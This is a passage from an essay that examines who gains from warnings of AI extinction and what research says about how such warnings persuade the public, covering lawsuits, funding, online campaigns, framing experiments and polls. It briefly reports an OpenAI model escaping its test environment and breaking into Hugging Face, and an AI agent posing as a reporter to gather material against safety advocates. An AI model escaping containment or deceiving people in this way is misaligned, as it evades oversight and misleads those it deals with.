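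In this version of the self-interest charge, the companies want relief from competing with one another more than protection from newcomers. Racing is expensive, and if all the leaders slow down together, each can spend less without losing its place. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down alone. They cite the July statement in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

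That sentence supports either reading. People who honestly feared the race would want everybody to slow down at once, and so would a cartel. The difference is who makes the rules, and a slowdown that companies police among themselves deserves much more suspicion than one that Congress imposes. The employees who signed in July asked the government to support a global effort, and Amodei wrote in September that the government could mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

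The lawsuit also doesn't support the view that the danger is imaginary. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He complained that some critics believe a company's claims about its product and repeat them with horror instead of delight, which still advertises the product. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, who can win attention and grants by attacking powers that a technology does not have. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who says a product might end the world is also saying that it is the most powerful product ever made.

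In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The myth presents the danger as proof of their genius and technical progress as a law of nature. Ball does not accuse them of lying. He thinks the myth has been so successful that they now seem to believe it, and that most journalists have treated anyone who builds AI as an authority on what it will do.

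Ball's complaint about journalists is sound. But his article calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". The story is older than the industry. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener told versions of it before there were AI products to sell. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom was marketing an AI product.

Danger has sometimes made good publicity. OpenAI probably got far more coverage for GPT-2 in 2019 by withholding it than it would have got by releasing it. Warnings also didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast and would have attracted them anyway, so this doesn't mean that the warnings did.

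Jensen Huang of Nvidia believes that doomsday stories scare investment away, which is the opposite of the advertising theory. He and Ball cannot both be right about the main effect. No study has measured it, and it may depend on the audience, since a frighteningly capable model might impress a business customer but make a legislator want to ban it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has warned of risks even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He presents this as a disadvantage, but a reputation for honesty about danger can greatly benefit a company that sells trustworthy AI.

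The advertising theory best explains vague statements by executives who are launching a product, but it poorly explains requests that would hurt sales, such as withholding a model the company could sell. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

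### Who pays for the alarm

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to fund AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the advisers and paid their salaries. Many people around the foundation belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to see AI as one of the greatest dangers. Critics told Politico that the advisers might steer legislators towards extinction risk and towards licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had also been an early investor in Anthropic.

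More partisan writers go further. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of setting up the group Humans First to win over conservatives. According to the article, they recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's programme as a co-founder, got Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign the founding document, and hid the group's origins. Even if this is accurate, it describes how campaigners found allies, and Bannon could judge the document for himself before signing it.

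Safety groups do spend money to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that they were approaching science educators and other online creators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers. The British non-profit ControlAI has worked with creators on videos such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a title that is alarmist whatever one thinks of the risk.

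The donor charge is therefore partly true. A few rich people pay for much of the work on extinction risk, and without them the public would hear less about it. But donors usually find people who already share their fears. Yudkowsky, for example, was writing about dangerous AI long before Open Philanthropy existed. Agreement among people funded by the same foundation is weak evidence, since the foundation may have chosen them for their views. Katja Grace's survey is better evidence of concern. Open Philanthropy has funded her organisation too, but the survey's answers came from ordinary AI researchers.

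### Money against the warnings

Investors and technology executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's backers, including Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million in total.

The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running for Congress. Bores said of the industry, "They sound terrified." Semafor judged in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack helped him, because he had not been close to leading a crowded field until the industry singled him out.

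A sister organisation, Build American AI, has tried to influence opinion less openly. According to the newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies offered online influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. So both sides pay people to spread fear, either of AI itself or of a foreign country that might get it first.

Brockman's actions do not fit easily with the theory that OpenAI warns of extinction to sell its products. On 30 November 2026 he and Sam Altman published a memo asking for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, but he also gave money to a committee that fights politicians who regulate AI. That donation would be strange if he thought fear was good for business. His actions fit better with the less flattering explanation that the company is happy to discuss limits in general but opposes particular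 laws. Anthropic, on the other side, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips that train and run AI, so a halt or serious slowdown would cut its sales. Its views on China also suit its business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Huang and Amodei as having been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Huang wants to sell chips in China, while Amodei wants those sales stopped, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Both men cite the national interest, and both would profit from getting their way.

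Sacks is an investor himself. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the White House. He denied any conflict of interest. In September 2026 he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns part of an AI company should discount this reassurance too.

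### Ten thousand posts

Days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made AI risk front-page news, people on X began attacking safety advocates in large numbers. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, tried to find out who they were. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine themes, including attacks on the research group METR and claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary.

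Johnston found that versions of these arguments had long been around, but each spiked right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay. Much of the posting came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. He named Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, among others. He also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who see the warnings as industry hype.

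This is useful evidence that people with money at stake helped to spread the attacks, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. People who disagreed with a huge news story would likely cause a spike in posts even if they reacted separately, and safety advocates must have posted more that week too. To show coordination, an investigator would need evidence of payments, instructions or shared drafts. Johnston also chose accounts because they were making these attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism comes from the industry. Keyword searches miss posts that use other words, and the results depend on how well he and his software sorted the posts they found.

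Johnston has interests of his own. He once ranked his group, the Midas Project, first on his ballot in a vote on how to divide donations among effective altruist causes, and admitted that this felt "a bit icky". The group therefore competes for money from the movement that the posts attack. OpenAI had also subpoenaed it in 2025, during the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. But Johnston also writes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the warnings and that they deserve scepticism too.

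Much of the other evidence of hidden campaigning comes from Johnston or his colleagues. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* pointed out suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. Similar wording suggests a common source but does not show who paid, if anyone did. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* recounts how "Michael Chen", a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus, asked the group to comment on anti-AI radicalism. Johnston's newsletter, Model Republic, concluded that Chen was an AI agent and that the site's ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

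The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, makes a more serious allegation. Its *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* credits the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz with linking a network of abusive anonymous accounts to people connected to the committee. These reports would be more credible if investigators outside the dispute confirmed them.

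### When a motive matters

Samuel Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits as hard if a child shoots it. Stuart Russell's case that an uncertain machine should let its owner switch it off is an argument in this sense, because anyone can check the arithmetic, and the result would be the same if a chip maker had paid for it. The founders of Mechanize hope to make money by automating human work, but their complaint that no behaviour could count against Yudkowsky's theory can be judged on its merits just as easily.

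A speaker's motive greatly affects how much a warning such as "I have seen the systems and I am frightened" should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 20 per cent, then hears a warning from someone who benefits from giving it whether or not the danger is real. If that speaker had a 90 per cent chance of warning if the danger were real and an 80 per cent chance if it were not, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 22 per cent. If the warning came instead from someone with a 60 per cent chance of giving it if the danger were real and a 10 per cent chance if it were not, the listener should raise the estimate to 60 per cent.

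A bad motive can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. An investor's reassurance can likewise be weak evidence of safety. If the investor would reassure people 90 per cent of the time when AI was safe and 80 per cent of the time when it was dangerous, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 20 per cent should lower it only to about 18 per cent.

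Much of the current debate depends on facts that only the companies have, such as what their unreleased models do in tests. Outsiders cannot check claims about these facts, however logical the argument built on them, so they have to ask who is making the claims and what the company chose not to publish. This is why Karpf's question about evaluators' salaries matters so much.

The people who speak about AI risk have very different incentives.

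| Group | What they can gain by warning | What they can gain by reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Attention, grants, influence on policy | Research money and computing power from companies |
| Non-profit staff | Salaries from donors who fear AI | Very little |
| Company staff | The sense of doing momentous work | Pay, shares and promotion |
| Executives | Publicity, a responsible image, rules that suit them | Sales, and less evidence for people who sue |
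| Investors and chip makers | Very little | Lighter rules and higher demand |

Tech Policy Press has argued that this variety makes safety advocates harder to dismiss as a group. They come from many countries and professions, and their financial interest in AI ranges from large to none. This answers anyone who calls the whole warning a sales pitch, but it is less useful for judging a particular person, because few people are completely independent. In October 2026, according to a headline in Transformer, the academic Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. But he also founded a non-profit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky has never worked for one of these companies and lives on donations and book sales.

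The sceptics' interests are just as mixed. Yann LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded his own AI company. Pinker and Emily Bender are university professors who do not depend on AI sales, although both have written books that would look worse if the warnings proved right.

Testimony is most informative when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed he would lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Few people would risk that much for publicity, so his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but he could still be wrong about how AI will behave.

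## How researchers word the warning, and what moves an audience

Most people come across the extinction warning as a headline, a number or a story, and never hear about a sacrifice like Kokotajlo's. Whoever writes the warning has to decide how frightening, detailed and definite to make it. There is plenty of advice on these choices but only a few experiments.

### One sentence that rivals could sign

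In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in favour of making the prevention of extinction by AI "a global priority", along with work on dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An open letter two months earlier had asked people to endorse a six-month pause, which some who feared AI disliked. The statement proposed no remedy, so it gave them little to disagree with. Its signatures also made it much harder to claim that nobody who works on AI believes in the danger.

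The drawback is that the sentence is vague. It contains no probability, date or policy, so Sam Altman could sign it and go on building larger models. The word "priority" also prompts people to rank problems. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26 per cent disagreed. Asked why, 36 per cent of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, and they often named climate change, which the sentence leaves out. On those figures, about 9 per cent of the public rejected the statement at least partly because of the word "priority".

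Agreeing with a sentence is also easy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement and the pause letter, and they complain that years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. But the statement was meant for experts and officials at least as much as for the public, and nobody seems to have tested whether a longer text would have done better.

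### Stating a probability

A stated p(doom) is less vague than a phrase like "a serious risk", which might mean one chance in a thousand or one in two. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent rules out both. Giving numbers also lets two people see whether they disagree more or less than they thought.

However, a bare percentage leaves out its conditions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 40 per cent if companies carry on as they like and 4 per cent if governments step in, and thinks the two futures equally likely. Their overall p(doom) is 22 per cent, but they could honestly give any of the three figures. A journalist who compared one person's 40 with another's 22 might report a disagreement that didn't exist. When the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".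 Stating the condition is good practice, though this one probably raised the answers.

Sceptics complain that such numbers merely express moods, which is an objection to their accuracy rather than their persuasiveness. No published experiment appears to have compared a warning that includes a probability with the same warning expressed only in words, so advice to lead with one's p(doom), or never to mention it, is guesswork.

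### Telling a story with dates

Unlike the one-sentence statement, "AI 2027" describes month by month how AI might take over, partly because readers often ask how a computer program could kill anybody. A story with dates gives them an answer, and it gives critics something to check (so far its forecasts about AI's abilities have held up well). But readers may mistake one possible path for a firm prediction, and then dismiss the whole warning when a date passes.

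Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the story in "AI 2027" works on the public. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, even when they know about this tendency. Anything that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, and a scenario built on such growth will feel absurd to a reader who expects steady progress. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether "AI 2027" has this effect on readers.

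Older research suggests the reverse. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question added a Soviet invasion of Poland, although a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The added detail made the story easier to believe. If AI scenarios persuade people in this way, they do it partly through a mistake, and an honest author should say how unlikely the exact sequence of events is.

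### The language of ordinary engineering

Stuart Russell compares AI safety with nuclear containment, which presents the warning as part of competent work. The weakness of this comparison is that ordinary safety sounds like something other people are already handling. Because engineers inspect aircraft, few passengers worry about them. An audience may likewise conclude that AI needs a few more inspectors, which is roughly LeCun's view but far from Yudkowsky's.

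Nobody seems to have tested Russell's comparison on the public either. A little evidence comes from the methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues. The institute asked 250 people what AI was, and some described a conscious, independent being. Each person then read one of five definitions, all of which presented AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards 21 per cent said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions left people less focused on consciousness. Such a definition might help a speaker who wants the audience to forget about film robots, but it could also leave the audience wondering how a system that finds patterns could take over the world.

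FrameWorks also ran three randomised experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, and then answered questions about AI and policy. In May 2026 the FrameWorks Institute advised communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The experiments don't support reading this as advice against talk of extinction, because they didn't test a warning that AI may kill everyone. All the messages were about understanding AI and the bias in it, and the experiments ended just as GPT-4 came out.

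### Does frightening people backfire?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their book a blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its defenders would say that people who expect everyone to die should say so, since softer words would mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues think such wording catches attention but then fails to persuade. They rely on terror management theory, the psychological theory that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world and reject the message.

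Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group that received a frightening message with those of a group that received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people towards the recommended view or action by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). That effect is modest but useful for a public campaign. If the results followed a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended view or action than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

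Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for a point at which fear becomes counterproductive, but very frightening messages did not do reliably worse than moderately frightening ones. They used the 89 studies whose messages explicitly mentioned death to test three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should do better or worse. The data supported none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right that people avoid thinking about extinction, but the theory they use to explain it did poorly in this test.

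Dolores Albarracín, one of the team, said of fear appeals in the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". She was describing averages across kinds of message and audience. Some individual experiments did backfire, including one in which 45 people committed to driving after drinking moved against the message by about a standard deviation. The results varied so much that the average effect of 0.29 is a poor guide to any single campaign.

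Frightening messages worked better when they included what psychologists call an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will protect them. In one of the larger experiments, by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, anti-smoking messages with weak efficacy information had no effect on smokers' intentions, while messages with strong efficacy information shifted those intentions by 0.81 standard deviations. On average, frightening messages without efficacy statements were less effective but not harmful, contrary to what some theorists had predicted. Fear also worked better when the message recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when it recommended a habit.

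A person who fears AI can write to a legislator or sign a petition in a few minutes, but it is much harder to assure them that this will work. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk, whereas the effect of a letter depends on what thousands of strangers and several governments do. The health studies therefore support telling people about a specific, realistic step, but they can't show how much this would help when the step is so small compared with the danger.

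The health research is also disputed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics, including Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who think fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. Much of the evidence is about what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

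### Fear and hope about AI

The closest thing to a direct test is Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing about the danger, while the others read one of three articles, each of which explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article emphasized the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

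The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect.

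Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles increased it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were too small to justify the claim, in an automatic summary posted below Roniger's account, that hope creates more support for regulation. Within the groups, people who felt more fear favoured regulation more, as did people who thought it would be effective. This fits the health research fairly well, since someone who believes a remedy will work has a reason to act on their fear.

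Roniger urges caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles, such as a clumsy example, could explain the differences. The results are still evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them dismiss the danger. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines also raised concern about extinction, support the same conclusion.

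A one-sentence warning has much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which one group of Americans read that some people think AI could disrupt lives and end humanity. In that group, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of people who read a sentence about social progress and 58 per cent of those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which had no detectable effect on opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. Communicators are often told to avoid pictures of the Terminator, and such pictures might still make an article look silly.

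### Extinction, or jobs and children?

Trippenbach and colleagues want strict rules on dangerous AI, and think talking about other issues is the way to get them. Philip Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

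Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Researchers use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people asked to rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. The message about jobs ranked first, and the one about children ranked second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

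The method only ranks the messages against each other, so one would come last whether all 18 made people more likely to sign a petition or none did. The researchers had no control group that saw no messages, and they didn't measure whether anyone signed anything. The ranking of themes also depends on a few sentences. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's score rises to about average. Three differently worded messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

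Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who expects warnings of extinction to rouse the public by themselves. But if campaigners talk about jobs and children instead, people may demand measures that don't reduce the risk of extinction. A law that protects teenagers from chatbots, for example, would not stop a company from training a superintelligence. Opponents also already accuse safety groups of hiding their aims, and audiences may feel tricked if they learn that a campaign about jobs was meant to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test for this.

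### Choosing who speaks

A warning from an unexpected person can reach people who distrust those who usually give it. That was part of the appeal of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak signed. The heads of AI companies are another obvious choice of messenger, because they seem to be speaking against their own products.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that citing the heads of AI companies is a poor way to persuade conservatives. Engagious, an American opinion-research firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they like. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and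 Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says what had sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real. The new script also admitted that the danger resembles science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001* and *Star Trek*.

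This was not a randomised experiment. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for instance replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The August participants may also have differed from the July ones. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or any scores. The result is still plausible, because a listener can accept that a break-in happened without trusting any executive. A speaker who uses the story should add that OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards.

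In the July groups, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners for such measures don't need to convince people that extinction is likely. The finding is less helpful to advocates of a halt, because a ban on superintelligence is hard to justify on any other ground. The groups were also unimpressed by a techno-optimist script and did not believe its claims about health, food and the economy.

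Each new ally in a broad coalition brings opponents, a drawback that focus groups don't measure. A person who respects Wozniak, for example, may be put off by Bannon. No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same statement with different lists of signatories.

In Sweden, academics have been the most common messengers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Sweden's best-known commentators on AI extinction, Tegmark and Häggström, are also academics. From 2022, however, the opinion pieces put more emphasis on near-term risks.

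Speakers also have to decide how to respond to the word "doomer". Field treats "doomer" and "accelerationist" as signs that the online argument has become tribal. Many speakers reject the label as inaccurate, but spending the first minute of an interview on this repeats the word to everyone listening and leaves less time to discuss the danger. Some people jokingly call themselves doomers, which avoids the quarrel but may confirm the stereotype. None of these tactics seems to have been tested.

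### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 with Greg Kestin, who raised common objections, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. Audience questions followed. Kestin and Soares (2026) report surveys of the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

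The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates.

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as the estimate, so a few people moving up can raise the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

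How much people moved depended on how much they said they already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about it before.) The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts were not held back by starting near 100 per cent. The simplest explanation is that they had heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have understood the objections better. But there were only ten experts, and only two of them lowered their estimates. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8 per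 cent chance that none of the ten would do so.

The audience was also self-selected. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are more open to the idea than people who stay at home. Before Soares spoke, this audience's median answer was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in Grace's 2023 survey. Some of that gap arises because the Harvard question assumed that companies would face no interference. A talk that moves such an audience might have no effect on a random group of Americans, or it might move them more, since they would have more room to change.

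The study also had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have randomly sent half the volunteers to a talk on another subject and given everybody the same two surveys. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people, or of guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. The survey asked people only after the talk how much they had known beforehand, so the talk may have affected that answer too. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted even a day. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin are open about most of these limits.

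Other before-and-after studies also gave everyone the same treatment, with no comparison group. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after about three minutes of material. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after seeing media items about extinction. Such studies show that people can take in the argument quickly, but they can't show how much of the change is politeness.

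At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the audience moved the other way. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Support for Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won, because the winner is the side that gains votes, but a change of three points could come from a few people who voted only once. Kestin raised objections at Harvard as a moderator, whereas LeCun and Mitchell were trying to win. People may well find the warning less convincing when an expert on the same stage disputes it, but the two audiences also differed in almost every other way.

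### What the news did with the warnings

Far more people read the news than attend such events. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published between the end of May 2022 and the end of May 2023. ChatGPT came out midway through that period. They used software to label the "semantic frames" in every sentence that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. "Warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker, a listener and a danger.

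After ChatGPT's release, danger-related frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of the total, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. These are fairly small changes in proportion, but the number of sentences mentioning AI rose about sevenfold, so the amount of danger language in the sample rose about ninefold.

The "Warning" frame's share of the total grew up to threefold. Ryazanov and colleagues see this as a shift towards caution and perhaps alarmism. A simpler explanation is that more people were issuing warnings. The sample includes the March 2023 letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and a journalist who reports a scientist's warning is not necessarily raising an alarm.

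Two readers separately sorted 400 of the sentences that contained danger-related frames by what the danger was. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from practical worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent. A growing share of the warnings therefore had the same weakness as the one-sentence statement, in that they did not say what might go wrong.

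Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their sample excludes paywalled newspapers, such as the *New York Times*, and ends in May 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) followed coverage in six countries until October 2024, using an AI model to sort the harms that articles described. When right-leaning American outlets covered failures of AI safety, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that was unreliable or easy to misuse. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with examples but do not count how often each kind of story appeared. The contrast still suggests that the conservatives in Engagious's July groups had some chance to read about extinction before they heard that Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried about it.

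## What the public believes, and how the question became partisan

American liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry about extinction from AI, although right-leaning outlets wrote more about it. This split is recent, and it doesn't simply divide people who love AI from people who oppose it. In the autumn of 2026, large numbers of Americans expected AI to help science, feared for jobs, and wanted companies to go more slowly.

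### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered people four answers on the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 47 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. By ITIF's definition, about three-quarters of Americans would now count as Luddites on AI.

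The same poll found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. Nearly everyone supports safety when it has no downside, so including one in the question makes the result more impressive.

A poll with only two answers makes the public look more divided, because someone who wants both the benefits of AI and a slower pace has no good answer to choose. In one such poll, Public First, a London firm, interviewed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 per cent said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits.

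People's feelings about AI are also mixed. Between 31 March and 2 April, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many words as they liked. They chose nearly three on average. The most common were "cautious", at 54 per cent, and "concerned", at 47, but 31 per cent chose "curious" and 23 per cent "hopeful". Three-quarters wanted more regulation of AI and only 4 per cent wanted less.

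They were also more pessimistic about society than about themselves. Forty-six per cent expected AI to affect society for the worse and 31 per cent for the better, while 28 per cent expected it to affect their own lives for the worse and 31 per cent for the better. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows the same pattern for generative AI, which produces text and pictures. About 40 per cent of Americans called it very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 per cent called it that risky for themselves. People know their own lives at first hand and learn about society largely from the news, so a week of alarming headlines could quickly change their answers about society.

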